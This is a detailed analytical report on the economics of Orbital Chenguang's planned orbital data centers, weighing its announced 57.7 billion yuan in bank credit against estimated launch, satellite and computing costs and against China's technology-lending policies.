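The companies that disclose their borrowing are not a random sample. ADA Space disclosed its finances because it wanted to sell shares to the public, which a struggling startup could not easily do. Companies whose letters of intent led to no loans have little reason to announce it, so the known cases probably make credit announcements look more successful than they usually are.

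Comparing actual amounts is safer than comparing percentages. If Orbital Chenguang had borrowed 1 billion yuan, less than 2 percent of its announced credit, it would owe almost three times as much as ADA Space did in March 2026. It would carry that debt with one test satellite in orbit, no profits, and less than a third as much investor money as ADA Space and its subsidiaries raised between 2023 and 2025.

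## How much money the plan could use

The first phase of Orbital Chenguang's plan would probably cost less than 1 billion yuan, under 2 percent of the credit announced in April 2026. A one-gigawatt data center in orbit would cost several times the full credit, even on the most optimistic assumptions. The credit is closest to the amount the second phase might need, but only if launches become much cheaper and chips more efficient.

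The company has published no budget, so these estimates are based on its technical targets, Chinese launch prices and mostly American engineering studies. Dollar figures are converted at about 6.87 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by the April reports.

### What Chenguang-1 can do

A Lijian-1 rocket carried Chenguang-1 and four other satellites into orbit from northwest China on 24 July 2026. *力箭一号“一箭5星”发射成功* (付, 2026) reports that Orbital Chenguang did the overall design of Chenguang-1 and Spacety built it. *力箭一号遥十五“一箭5星”，搭载智算载荷的卫星入轨* (宋, 2026) reports that Chenguang-1 carries a commercial computing server and a small camera for observing the Earth.

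The server has eight processor cards. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua University told Beijing Daily that this makes it a basic building block of a data center, though centers on the ground have thousands of cards (*京研“算力上天”技术启动验证*, 2026). The same article gives the satellite's altitude as more than 700 kilometers, while other accounts give roughly 500.

Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms and can do 25,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit integers. By comparison, the twelve satellites of the Three-Body constellation, which ADA Space launched in 2025, have a combined capacity of 5,000 trillion, according to Guangming Daily's *太空互联网离我们还有多远？* (2026). The two figures may be for different kinds of arithmetic, so the real gap could be smaller.

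The satellite also tests two ways of supplying power. Its solar arrays concentrate sunlight onto the cells, so they need less of the expensive cell material, and its main electrical circuit runs at 270 volts. At that voltage, 6 kilowatts requires a current of about 22 amperes, compared with 214 at the 28 volts common on smaller satellites, so the cables can be thinner and lighter. Zhang Shancong said that no other spacecraft in orbit has a higher circuit voltage.

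The satellite had passed its planned tests by the time its trial service began in late November. It had also run four specialist and two general AI models for users including China Mobile's research institute. People's Daily's *北京发布太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台* (2026) confirmed on 5 December that the service was open to space and AI organizations across China. 北京青年报 reported that Beijing's two test platforms of this kind had opened to more than 100 users by November, but the accounts give no revenue figures for them.

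The tests show lenders that the company can get a server working in orbit, but not yet how long it will last, since the satellite had been up for only about four months.

### The launch bill at today's prices

In September 2026, Xu Guoguang gave a launch price of about 40,000 yuan per kilogram to a 500-kilometer orbit. At that price, 57.7 billion yuan would pay to launch about 1,440 tonnes and leave nothing for the satellites. Lijian-1, the rocket that carried Chenguang-1, had put just over 16 tonnes into orbit in its first fifteen flights. Launching to the planned 700 to 800 kilometers would cost somewhat more, because a rocket can carry less to a higher orbit.

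How much computing those 1,440 tonnes would provide depends on the mass of a satellite per kilowatt of power:

Launch cost = power in kilowatts × kilograms per kilowatt × price per kilogram

If the satellites weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, much less than real satellites do, the 200 kilowatts planned for the first phase would weigh 2 tonnes and cost 80 million yuan to launch. One gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes and cost 400 billion yuan to launch.

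*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated a mass of 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. NSDPI used 37 watts per kilogram, or about 27 kilograms per kilowatt, based on a mass-produced Starlink satellite. Chenguang-1 has a mass of about 67 kilograms per kilowatt of maximum power.

| Mass per kilowatt | Basis | Launching 200 kilowatts | Launching one gigawatt | Power that 57.7 billion yuan could launch |
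|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | Illustration | 80 million yuan | 400 billion yuan | 144 megawatts |
| 27 kg | NSDPI | 216 million yuan | 1.08 trillion yuan | 53 megawatts |
| 34 kg | Turyshev, low | 272 million yuan | 1.36 trillion yuan | 42 megawatts |
| 59 kg | Turyshev, high | 472 million yuan | 2.36 trillion yuan | 24 megawatts |
| 67 kg | Chenguang-1 | 533 million yuan | 2.67 trillion yuan | 22 megawatts |

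The rows are not perfectly comparable. Turyshev counts only the power that reaches the computers, while the figure for Chenguang-1 includes power for the rest of the satellite. Chenguang-1 would look even heavier relative to its power if it were measured Turyshev's way. But it is a small test satellite, and larger ones can spread the mass of their radios, thrusters and control systems over more computing.

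SpaceX has designed a computing satellite that would supply 100 kilowatts from solar arrays almost 170 meters long, according to PVTIME's *SpaceX Unveils 170-Metre Space Solar Arrays* (2026). Two of these satellites would provide as much power as Orbital Chenguang's whole first phase.

The final system would need much larger spacecraft. If one gigawatt were split evenly among the sixteen spacecraft in the company's plan, each would have to supply 62.5 megawatts and, by Turyshev's figures, would weigh roughly 2,100 to 3,700 tonnes, compared with about 420 tonnes for the International Space Station. No rocket could launch a spacecraft that heavy in one piece, which is why the plan depends on learning to assemble structures in orbit.

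### Why a kilowatt in orbit is so heavy

Most of the weight is equipment for supplying power and getting rid of heat. In Turyshev's main example, solar panels, batteries and radiators weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt, not counting the rest of the spacecraft.

In the example, each megawatt delivered to the computers requires 5,640 square meters of new solar panels. About 7.7 megawatts of sunlight would fall on that area, but only 13 percent would reach the computers because the cells convert only part of the light, the panels degrade with age, and some of the power goes to recharging batteries or running other equipment. A gigawatt would require more than five square kilometers of panels.

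Lighter, cheaper solar panels would cut both launch and hardware costs. Chinese manufacturers including Trina Solar and GCL formed an alliance in June 2026 to develop solar power for space, according to Yicai's *Chinese Solar Giants Venture Into Space Power With Lower-Cost PV Tech* (2026). They are investing in perovskites, a class of materials that could make panels much cheaper.

The size of the radiators depends mainly on how hot they run:

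Watts per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × (temperature in kelvin)⁴

Emissivity is 1 for a perfect radiator and slightly less for a good real one. At 45°C, or 318 kelvin, a perfect surface radiates about 580 watts per square meter. Real radiators also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. 刘 (2026) reported in *让算力在太空跑起来？* that Wen Yonggang's team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore puts the practical figure at 400 to 500 watts per square meter for radiators at 40 to 50°C. A surface at 80°C would radiate about 50% more than one at 45°C, but the chips would have to run hotter too.

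Wen's team is developing a flexible radiator that would weigh 1 to 2 kilograms per square meter. If the team succeeded, the radiators for a one-gigawatt data center would weigh 2,000 to 5,000 tonnes. Launching just the radiators would cost 80 to 200 billion yuan at the September price. Even the low end of that range is more than the entire 57.7 billion yuan in credit.

Experts disagree about how serious the cooling problem is. Zheng Wen, a satellite researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said cooling and radiation are the main reasons nobody has yet done large-scale computing in space, according to China National Radio's *中国科学家为何要把算力“打”上天？* (2026). The research group Forethought considers cooling manageable. Its *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that advanced radiators would make up only 2 to 5 percent of the total cost, although nobody has yet deployed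 such radiators at the size needed.

Launch prices explain much of this disagreement. Forethought assumed prices of $50 to $250 per kilogram, compared with about $5,800 for a Chinese launch in September 2026. At the Chinese price, launching a few kilograms of radiator per kilowatt becomes a major expense.

Radiation affects how long the computers last. High-energy particles can damage a chip permanently, or flip a bit in it from 0 to 1 and corrupt the result. Wen's team is working on software that tolerates such errors, but has tested it mainly in simulations.

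Operators can replace failed chips in a data center on the ground, but normally not in orbit. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year, which would leave about 62 percent after five years (0.91⁵). The operator would have to keep launching replacements or accept declining capacity. Forethought also assumes that the satellites are written off after five years, so a ten-year loan could outlast the satellites it paid for.

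### What reusable rockets would change

Li Chao, who leads technical work on the Three-Body constellation, told Guangming Daily that "high freight costs are the most practical problem." Chinese companies are trying to cut those costs by recovering and reusing rockets. Hu reported that the Long March 10B and Zhuque-3 had each returned a first stage by September 2026. Guangming Daily said China's reusable rockets were only now moving from proving the technology to engineering validation.

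Recovering the first stage achieves only part of the possible saving, because the rocket still throws away its upper stage. Forethought estimates that launching on SpaceX's Starship, a much larger rocket, would cost about $475 per kilogram if the rocket were used once. Reusing the first stage ten times would cut this to $228, and reusing both stages ten times would cut it to $93. If each stage flew 25 times, the cost would be about $51.

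The next table gives the cost of launching a one-gigawatt data center at several launch prices, assuming 40 kilograms per kilowatt, which is within Turyshev's range. The halved Chinese price illustrates what reusing first stages might achieve and is not a forecast.

| Launch price per kilogram | Basis | Cost to launch one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 yuan | Chinese price, September 2026 | 1.6 trillion yuan |
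| 20,000 yuan | Chinese price, halved | 800 billion yuan |
| $1,500 (10,300 yuan) | Present-day price in Forethought's model | 412 billion yuan |
| $250 (1,720 yuan) | Forethought's cautious case | 69 billion yuan |
| $100 (690 yuan) | Forethought's middle case | 27 billion yuan |
| $50 (340 yuan) | Forethought's optimistic case | 14 billion yuan |

The launch price would have to fall 96 percent, to about 1,440 yuan per kilogram, for 57.7 billion yuan to cover the launch alone. This is close to the $200 per kilogram that Google's Suncatcher project suggested launches might reach in the mid-2030s. Harper's *The $200/kg Threshold* points out that Google compared only the cost of launch with the electricity bill of a data center on Earth, and left out the computers, solar arrays, radiators and other hardware. The comparison therefore doesn't show that computing in orbit becomes cheaper than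 on the ground at $200 per kilogram, as people often assume.

Orbital Chenguang would almost certainly have to use Chinese rockets, so a cheap Starship would not help it directly. Forethought does not expect China's closest equivalent, the Long March 9, to fly before 2030. Xia Dongkun, an executive at the rocket company Galactic Energy, told Hu (胡) that China has more satellites waiting than rockets to carry them. Orbital Chenguang might therefore have to wait for a launch even with billions in bank credit.

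### Optimistic and skeptical estimates for one gigawatt

Launch is only part of the cost. Forethought estimates that the computers for a one-gigawatt data center would cost $25.6 billion, or about 176 billion yuan. The announced credit would cover about a third of that amount.

Estimates of the full cost published in 2026 vary more than fourfold. Forethought's and NSDPI's figures both cover five years, but only Forethought's include computers. *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), by the research firm Futurum, gives a price per watt excluding computers, which the table converts to a price for one gigawatt.

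| Estimate | In orbit | On the ground | Computers included | Main assumption for orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, optimistic | $30.3 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion | Yes | Launch at $50 per kilogram, with much lighter hardware |
| Forethought, middle | $35.0 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion | Yes | Launch at $100 per kilogram |
| Forethought, cautious | $48.2 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion | Yes | Launch at $250 per kilogram |
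| Futurum | About $75 billion | About $17 billion | No | Launch accounts for most of the gap |
| NSDPI | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion | No | Launch at $1,600 per kilogram and satellites at $22 per watt |

The comparison depends heavily on whether an estimate includes computers. Without them, NSDPI's data center in orbit costs about eight times as much as the one on the ground. Adding $25.6 billion of computers to each would lower the ratio to just under four, although the gap in dollars would stay the same.

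The consultancy Bain is more optimistic than NSDPI. It estimates that a group of satellites with 100 megawatts of computing would cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt today than a similar data center on the ground, if computers cost the same in both places. If that percentage applies to the total cost, including the computers, everything else must cost much more than 50 percent extra in space.

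The estimates differ most on launch costs. NSDPI used $1,600 per kilogram, which it described as the expected price for a fully reusable Starship. Forethought's estimate for a Starship that flies ten times is about one-seventeenth of that. Forethought's figures are costs to SpaceX, which could charge its customers much more.

Launch costs, however, explain only part of the gap. NSDPI's total would still be $58.9 billion if launch cost $1 per kilogram, because the satellites are expensive. NSDPI also assumes the satellites are in sunlight only 60 percent of the time, which is too low for Orbital Chenguang's dawn-dusk orbit.

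In NSDPI's model, the cost in orbit falls to $15.4 billion, slightly below the cost on the ground, only if several things improve at once. Launch costs would have to fall to $30 per kilogram and satellite hardware to $10 per watt, while each kilogram of satellite produced nearly three times as much power. The satellites would also have to be in sunlight 80 percent of the time, and chip failures and solar cell aging would each have to fall to 1 percent a year.

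Satellite prices depend heavily on mass production. The consultancy BCG expects orbital data centers to need tens of thousands of satellites, and says no operator has yet built all the capacity needed to produce them. It expects companies that make and launch their own satellites to benefit most, because they don't pay a supplier's profit margin at each stage. Orbital Chenguang had Spacety build its first satellite and paid to launch it on another company's rocket, so part of whatever it borrowed would go to its suppliers' margins.

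Turyshev instead calculated how much an operator could afford to pay. If a data center on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt and one in orbit weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the operator can spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching it. The Chinese launch price alone, $5,800 per kilogram, is 6 to 23 times that. The benchmarks come from the United States, and Turyshev warns that other countries need their own. Cheaper Chinese satellites would help, but could not make up for the launch price.

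By all these estimates, a gigawatt of data centers in orbit would cost more than the announced credit. Forethought's most optimistic case comes to about 208 billion yuan, or 3.6 times the credit. NSDPI's scenario in which orbital costs match those on the ground comes to 106 billion yuan, excluding computers. Even a gigawatt data center on the ground would cost at least about 250 billion yuan by Forethought's figures.

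### Matching the credit to the three phases

The table below combines Chinese launch prices with NSDPI's price for satellites and Forethought's price for computers. The mass ranges from Turyshev's lowest figure to Chenguang-1's. The upper figure for the first phase assumes that satellites built in small numbers cost ten times as much per watt as mass-produced Starlinks.

| Stage | Power | Launch | Satellites and computers | Total | Compared with 57.7 billion yuan |
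|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 200 kilowatts | 270–530 million yuan | 65–340 million yuan | 340–870 million yuan | 0.6–1.5 percent |
| Second phase | About 96 megawatts | 131–256 billion yuan | About 31 billion yuan | 162–287 billion yuan | 3–5 times |
| One final data center | One gigawatt | 1.4–2.7 trillion yuan | About 330 billion yuan | 1.7–3.0 trillion yuan | 29–52 times |

The totals leave out research, staff, ground stations, insurance and interest. Those costs matter most in the first phase, when the company is still developing its technology and has few satellites to spread them over. Even if they doubled the cost of the first phase, it would use only about 3 percent of the credit.

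The first phase also has the strongest commercial case. Satellites can send less than a tenth of their useful data to the ground, according to Guangming Daily, so processing it in orbit could save data that operators now throw away. Turyshev considers this a credible early use because it reduces how much data must be sent to Earth. Computing for customers on Earth, which Orbital Chenguang plans from 2028, would compete with data centers on the ground that are cheaper to build and repair.

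The power figure for the second phase is the least certain number in the table, because the company has published a computing target for 2030 but not the power it would need. At Chenguang-1's performance, reaching the target of 400,000 quadrillion operations per second would take 16,000 satellites of its size, with a combined power of 96 megawatts. If the target counts 16-bit calculations instead of simpler 4-bit ones, it could require about four times as much hardware.

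Better technology could let the credit cover this phase. If chips do twice as much work per watt by 2030 and Chinese launch prices have halved, the company would need about 48 megawatts. With Turyshev's range of masses, the total cost of launch, satellites and computers would then be roughly 48 to 72 billion yuan, a range that includes the announced 57.7 billion. This could easily be a coincidence, since slightly different assumptions would give a very different total, and nobody has reported that the banks or the company calculated the figure this way.

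The credit therefore looks much more like a limit on borrowing for later expansion than a budget for the satellites planned by 2027. If the first phase cost 870 million yuan, the upper estimate, and shareholders paid 20 percent, banks would lend about 700 million. A loan of several billion yuan before 2028 would suggest that the company had started its later phases early or was spending on something outside the published plan, such as data centers on the ground.

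## What Chinese policy asks banks to do for technology firms

Chinese policy presses banks to lend more to technology firms in general, though no published document appears to order any bank to lend to Orbital Chenguang. The policy also makes technology loans slightly cheaper for banks to fund and less risky for the staff who approve them. A bank therefore had good reasons to sign a credit agreement with a promising space company in April 2026, but much weaker reasons to lend it billions of yuan, because most of the official support is designed for small loans.

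### From the five-year plan to the bank branch

When the National People's Congress, China's legislature, opened on 5 March 2026, Premier Li Qiang named space among the industries that should support the economy, according to *China has declared the space industry a strategic "pivot industry"* (2026). Li also encouraged state-owned companies to let others try out new technology in their operations. That could be worth more to Orbital Chenguang than a loan, because the company would need paying customers to repay a loan.

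The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, came out later that month. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, described it as a roadmap for the space sector. The plan's list of "future industries", which 湖北日报 (2026) printed in full, includes quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, robots and other AI with a physical body, and 6G, but not computing in orbit. The plan calls for more investment in these industries and for ways to share the risk, but that passage does not require banks to take on that risk.

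At least one central official supports orbital data centers. Yu Guobin is a deputy director of the commercial space department at the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense. Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) reports that Yu spoke at a Beijing conference in April 2026, the month of the credit announcement, and called computing in space a zero-carbon alternative to data centers that are short of land and energy. Bankers would have noticed the speech, but Yu was praising a technology and did not instruct banks to lend.

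Banks receive their instructions through a separate chain of policies. In October 2023 China's leaders set five priorities for the financial system. One was technology finance (科技金融), which means loans, bonds, insurance and investment for technology firms. The State Council then issued guidance on all five, seven government departments wrote a work plan for technology finance, and local offices of the central bank, the People's Bank of China, turned the guidance and the plan into local targets.

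The central bank's Shenzhen branch published one of these local plans in 2025. By the end of 2027, the branch wants technology loans in the city to exceed 2.2 trillion yuan, and loans to technology firms to keep growing faster than total lending. Both targets are citywide, so a bank can contribute by lending to any suitable firm.

Technology loans in China came to 44.1 trillion yuan in June 2025, according to *PBOC To Boost Tech Loans Via Structural Tools*, a report by the financial news service MNI. In September 2026 they were growing at 12 percent a year, according to the central bank's third-quarter monetary policy report. To maintain that rate, banks have to find borrowers for more than 5 trillion yuan of additional technology loans every year. The 57.7 billion yuan announced for Orbital Chenguang is about 1 percent of that amount.

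Bank head offices usually divide their lending targets among branches. A branch manager in Beijing who needs more technology loans has a reason to approach a well-connected space company before other banks do. But only loans count toward the targets, so an unused credit line would not help the manager meet them. Signing an agreement still gives the branch a possible borrower for later years.

### The central bank's cheap money for technology loans

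The central bank's main tool for encouraging these loans is a relending facility, under which it lends to banks that have lent to technology firms. 新华社's *近4000亿元!科技创新和技术改造贷款加速落地* (2024) explains how it works:

1. Government departments draw up lists of suitable companies and projects.
2. A company applies to a bank for a loan.
3. The bank consults the lists and decides for itself whether to lend.
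4. If the loan qualifies, the central bank lends the bank all or part of the amount at a low interest rate.

The bank still has to repay the central bank if the company defaults, so it carries the whole risk of the loan. It also gets nothing from the facility for credit the client has not used.

The central bank set up the facility in April 2024 with one-year loans that banks could extend twice, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank unveils relending facility for sci-tech innovation* (2024). It has since expanded the facility three times. Caixin's *China expands loan support for tech innovations and equipment upgrades* describes the changes up to January 2026. 沈 (2026) reports the most recent change, made in September, in *中国人民银行调整完善若干货币政策工具，增加科技创新和技术改造再贷款额度2000亿元*.

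| Date | Size of the facility | Interest rate for banks | Share of each loan covered | Loans it could cover in full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 500 billion yuan | 1.75% | 60% | 833 billion yuan |
| May 2025 | 800 billion yuan | 1.5% | 60% | 1.33 trillion yuan |
| January 2026 | 1.2 trillion yuan | 1.25% | 60% | 2 trillion yuan |
| September 2026 | 1.4 trillion yuan | 1.25% | 100% | 1.4 trillion yuan |

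Since the September change, banks can get cheap funding for the full amount of a loan, but the facility can cover fewer loans than before, as the last column shows. Banks had made 1.5 trillion yuan of loans under the program by the end of April 2026, according to 证券时报's *央行：截至4月末银行发放科技创新和技术改造贷款1.5万亿元*. The facility would already be too small if banks wanted cheap funding for the full value of all those loans at once.

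The benefit to a bank is modest. Suppose a bank lends 100 million yuan at 3 percent, close to the average rate on new company loans in September 2026, and would otherwise pay 1.5 percent for the money. Borrowing from the central bank at 1.25 percent saves it 250,000 yuan a year. If the company fails and the bank loses 80 million yuan, the loss cancels a year's savings on 320 such loans. Cheap central bank money can no longer make a risky loan much more attractive because interest rates in China are already so low. Banks paid an average of 1.34 percent to borrow from each other overnight in the first nine months of 2026.

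#### Whether Orbital Chenguang would qualify

The facility covers loans to small and medium-sized technology firms and loans for new equipment. Under an official test from 2017, a small or medium-sized technology firm has at most 500 staff, 200 million yuan in annual sales and 200 million yuan in assets. Orbital Chenguang had probably raised about 375 million yuan by April 2026, so its assets may already have exceeded the limit. If not, a single large loan for satellites would almost certainly have pushed them over it.

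The company might qualify in other ways. CGTN reported that in January 2026 the central bank opened the facility to private small and medium-sized firms that spend heavily on research. Orbital Chenguang's research spending could help, but officials might not treat the company as private because the institute that controls it has city backing. The equipment part of the program also covers 14 sectors, including AI, according to Jiemian's *China expands tech upgrade relending program to 1.2 trillion yuan*. However, officials wrote those rules largely for businesses replacing old machinery, and these satellites would be the company's first generation.

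Past loan sizes are a better guide than the formal rules. By mid-November 2024, banks had signed contracts for almost 400 billion yuan with 1,737 companies and projects, an average of about 230 million yuan each. A loan of that size would be plausible for the first phase of Orbital Chenguang's plan, but its average credit line, at 4.8 billion yuan, is about 21 times as large.

The central bank gave its first list of nearly 7,000 companies to 21 banks, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank reports progress on relending facility for sci-tech innovation* (2024). These were the policy banks, the large state-owned banks and the national joint-stock banks. They included ten of the twelve banks that Orbital Chenguang named, but not Bank of Beijing or Bank of Hangzhou. Those two offered credit even though the central bank's relending facility initially gave them no cheap funding for it.

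### What happens to staff when a loan fails

Chinese banks often hold their staff personally responsible for bad loans. A loan officer can lose a bonus or promotion if a startup they lent to fails, but faces no penalty for rejecting one that later succeeds. Regulators have tried to correct this for years. In a 2021 notice on small businesses, the central bank told banks to make their staff willing and able to lend, and to make them "dare to lend" (敢贷).

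Regulators have used two main methods to encourage banks to lend to technology firms. They excuse staff from blame for a bad loan if the staff followed the bank's procedures (尽职免责), and they let a branch have more bad loans before its managers are penalized. China Daily's *Funding the tech future* (2026) reported that the limit on bad loans had risen to 3 percent at China's 2,187 bank branches that specialize in technology.

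This protection works for a branch with hundreds of small loans. If a branch lent 5 million yuan to each of 1,000 companies, 30 of them could fail and the branch would still be within the limit. A branch would need 160 billion yuan of technology loans for a single failed loan of 4.8 billion yuan to stay within 3 percent. Even if the specialist branches had made every technology loan in China in mid-2025, they would have averaged about 20 billion yuan each.

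The promise to excuse careful staff would not help much with a very large loan either, because an officer would have to show that the bank had checked how Orbital Chenguang could repay. In April 2026 the company had no profits and no satellite in orbit, so there was little to check. Signing a strategic agreement was much safer for the bank's staff because it left the judgment about repayment for later.

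By the end of September 2025, banks had given credit to 275,400 small and medium-sized technology firms, according to China Daily. The newspaper also reports an "approval rate" of 50.3 percent, which is probably the share of such firms that had credit. If so, almost half still had none after two years of official pressure.

Banks find it hard to value what technology companies own. Lin Jianhua, a former head of the central bank's Hubei branch, said in MNI's *PBOC To Enhance Tech, Green Fund Raising* in March 2026 that China still needed a national standard for valuing intangible assets such as patents and data. Lin also suggested that the government, insurers and banks share losses. Much of Orbital Chenguang's value is in designs and expertise, which a bank would have trouble pricing without such a standard.

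### Other ways the state puts money into technology firms

State money also reaches companies through investment funds, which have been at least as important as banks in the space industry. *Orbital geopolitics*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, examined 100 Chinese space companies. Government bodies invested directly in about 48 percent of their funding rounds, and state-linked investment firms took part in about 50 percent. Only 24 percent of the companies had disclosed no state-linked money. The four Beijing city funds that bought shares in Orbital Chenguang in May 2026 were therefore typical investors for the industry.

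The 57.7 billion yuan of credit was unusual. MERICS cites an estimate that total investment in China's commercial space sector was about 21 billion yuan in 2024. Twelve banks offered one startup 2.7 times that amount, which would have been a very large change in state support if the offers had been firm.

The central government set up a national venture capital fund in 2025. The science ministry has also worked with banks and local governments to create funds worth more than 350 billion yuan, an official named Pan said in remarks reported by China Daily in February 2026.

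From 2017 onwards, China's five largest state-owned commercial banks at the time set up **investment subsidiaries**, at first to exchange companies' bad debts for shares. In 2024 the regulator let these subsidiaries buy shares in technology firms in 18 cities, including Beijing. Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications each own one, and CITIC Bank, China Merchants Bank and Industrial Bank got permission to set up their own in 2025. Six of the twelve banks therefore have a way to invest in Orbital Chenguang, but none of the company's named investors appears to belong to any of them. Buying shares would have let those banks profit from the company's growth if they had been convinced of its prospects.

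**Loan guarantees.** Pan also mentioned a special guarantee plan for technology, according to China Services Info's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation*. Under the finance ministry's 2024 terms, the state-backed guarantee system can bear up to 80 percent of the risk on no more than about 30 million yuan per company. Such a guarantee would cover about 0.5 percent of a 4.8 billion yuan loan.

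**Interest subsidies.** The finance ministry pays part of the interest on some loans. For private small firms, the subsidy is 1.5 percentage points for up to two years, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. On a 100 million yuan loan at 3 percent, it would cut the company's annual interest from 3 million to 1.5 million yuan. That saving is six times the bank's gain from the relending facility in the earlier example, but the subsidy does not repay the bank if the borrower fails.

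Policy banks exist to finance government priorities, and the central bank lends them cheap long-term money to do so. 沈 reported that in September 2026 the central bank added six kinds of network, including computing networks, to the list of things they can fund this way, and cut the interest rate from 1.75 to 1.5 percent. If Beijing treated orbital data centers as national infrastructure, this would be a natural way to pay for them. None of the twelve banks that offered credit to Orbital Chenguang is a policy bank, and they made their offers five months before the change.

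The authorities increasingly use these tools together. Li Qiang called in January 2026 for the central bank and the finance ministry to coordinate their support, according to Caixin's *PBOC details coordinated policy playbook to steer credit* (2026). A small technology firm could in principle get a loan that the central bank funds, the finance ministry subsidizes and a state-backed guarantor insures. Orbital Chenguang has not announced any such support for its credit.

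### Bank of China's trillion yuan for AI

Large banks have created their own programs to support the national priorities. In January 2025, Bank of China said it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies throughout the AI industry, including at least 300 billion yuan through shares and bonds. The announcement came within days of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, releasing a model that rivaled leading American ones.

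The program gives Bank of China, the first lender on Orbital Chenguang's published list, a clear reason to be interested in a company that wants to run AI in orbit. At an even pace, the bank would have to provide 200 billion yuan of support a year. An average credit line of 4.8 billion yuan would be about 0.5 percent of the full program.

Bank of China promised "comprehensive financial support", which is broader than loans. It could include leases, guarantees, help with selling bonds, and possibly unused credit lines. If the bank counts credit lines as soon as it offers them, an agreement with Orbital Chenguang would have brought it closer to the trillion yuan it promised, even if it lent nothing. A large program of this kind is therefore stronger evidence that the bank wanted to sign credit agreements than that it wanted to make loans.

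### What Beijing has done for computing in space

Beijing's city government has done more for Orbital Chenguang than any central body has. Two city agencies presented the data center plan. One of them, the Administrative Commission of Zhongguancun Science Park, runs a technology district, and in 2023 nine central bodies approved a technology finance pilot zone for the district. The commission therefore deals with both space companies and banks, and could easily have introduced them.

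The city has backed more than one project, though. In June 2026 it approved an innovation center for space computing under Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and several leading companies. Xinhua's *Beijing Approves Space Computing Industry Innovation Center* (2026) lists six research areas, including heat-resistant chips, satellite platforms and AI models that run on limited power. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026) reports that the center opened in the Haidian district on 29 June with an expert committee of 30 and an alliance of 108 prospective members. It does not mention bank loans or Orbital Chenguang.

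The university had a longer record in orbit than Orbital Chenguang. It launched its Tiansuan constellation in 2021, and by August 2026 it had 16 satellites, seven ground stations and more than 100 users. Orbital Chenguang had not yet launched anything in April, so it would have been a surprising choice if the city had wanted banks to support a single group. The city may want several groups to try different approaches.

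The city approved the center more than a month after the credit was announced, so the center cannot be the reason for the credit. It is an example of how Beijing tends to help the industry, with research facilities, shared ground stations, introductions and some investment. These cost the city far less than guaranteeing 57.7 billion yuan of debt would.

Other cities are doing much the same. Xinhua's *China's Chengdu forges space computing hub amid national orbital push* (2026) reported that Chengdu's ADA Space plans 2,800 computing satellites by 2035 and that Shanghai is promoting the industry. Zhu Keli, who heads a research institute on the new economy, told Xinhua that the cities complement each other and avoid duplication. That seems optimistic, since several want large constellations whose services would be similar.

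### Whether the banks were following orders

The state may have directed the banks to make the twelve offers in support of the company, or the banks may have made them for their own commercial reasons, as statements of goodwill that committed them to little. Either is possible under Chinese law. The Commercial Bank Law requires banks to lend under the guidance of the state's industrial policy, but it also forbids anyone to force a bank to make a loan.

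Semafor and TechRepublic both leaned towards the first explanation. TechRepublic wrote that China was treating orbital data centers as infrastructure. The table compares what we would expect under each explanation with what happened.

| | If the state directed the banks | If the banks acted for their own reasons | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | An order or plan that names the company | General policy only | General policy only |
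| Choice of banks | Policy banks and the biggest state-owned banks | Any bank that wants the client | No policy bank, ICBC or China Construction Bank; mostly private Minsheng took part |
| Rival companies | Credit goes mainly to the chosen company | Banks also sign with its rivals | Agricultural Bank of China signed with a rival in September 2026 |
| Terms | Definite loans for a project, perhaps with a state guarantee | Ceilings and letters that leave each loan for later | Agreements or letters of intent; no guarantee reported |
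| Lending | Loans soon, despite the lack of profits | Little lending until the company has customers | No loan reported |

The lack of a published order doesn't rule out an informal request. Chinese regulators and officials often steer banks through meetings and telephone calls, a practice known as window guidance (窗口指导), and rarely publish what they said. Officials in Beijing could have asked twelve banks to support the company without leaving any public record. The Communist Party also has committees inside state-owned banks and appoints their top managers, which gives those managers good reason to follow informal requests.

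The choice of banks is stronger evidence against central direction. A government that wanted to finance a huge, risky infrastructure project over ten years would probably start with China Development Bank and would have less reason to involve Minsheng.

The banks' local owners do not seem to have directed them either. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank belongs to a city that is promoting its own space computing industry. Bank of Hangzhou offered credit to a Beijing company even though Hangzhou has Diwei'er, one of the two companies behind the rival Space String constellation. Local leaders using their banks to support the industry would presumably start with companies that pay taxes and employ people locally. The city of Beijing could more plausibly have asked Bank of Beijing and Huaxia Bank to offer credit, since both have ties to it.

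Banks had also been competing for attention in the space industry before April. In January 2026, a rocket launched at sea near Rizhao in Shandong carried satellites named after products of China Merchants Bank and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank, according to Wallstreetcn's *Banking Race in Space Infrastructure* (2026). Both banks offered credit to Orbital Chenguang three months later. Naming a satellite is a voluntary form of advertising to customers and the industry. An agreement with a space startup has similar publicity value, and a bank needs to hold little or no capital against an unused credit line.

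The startup could also become a useful client without borrowing, and the bank would lose only a little staff time if the company failed. The startup had just agreed to sell 170 million yuan of shares and would need somewhere to keep the money. Later it would need to pay employees and domestic or foreign suppliers, and it might want advice on a stock market listing.

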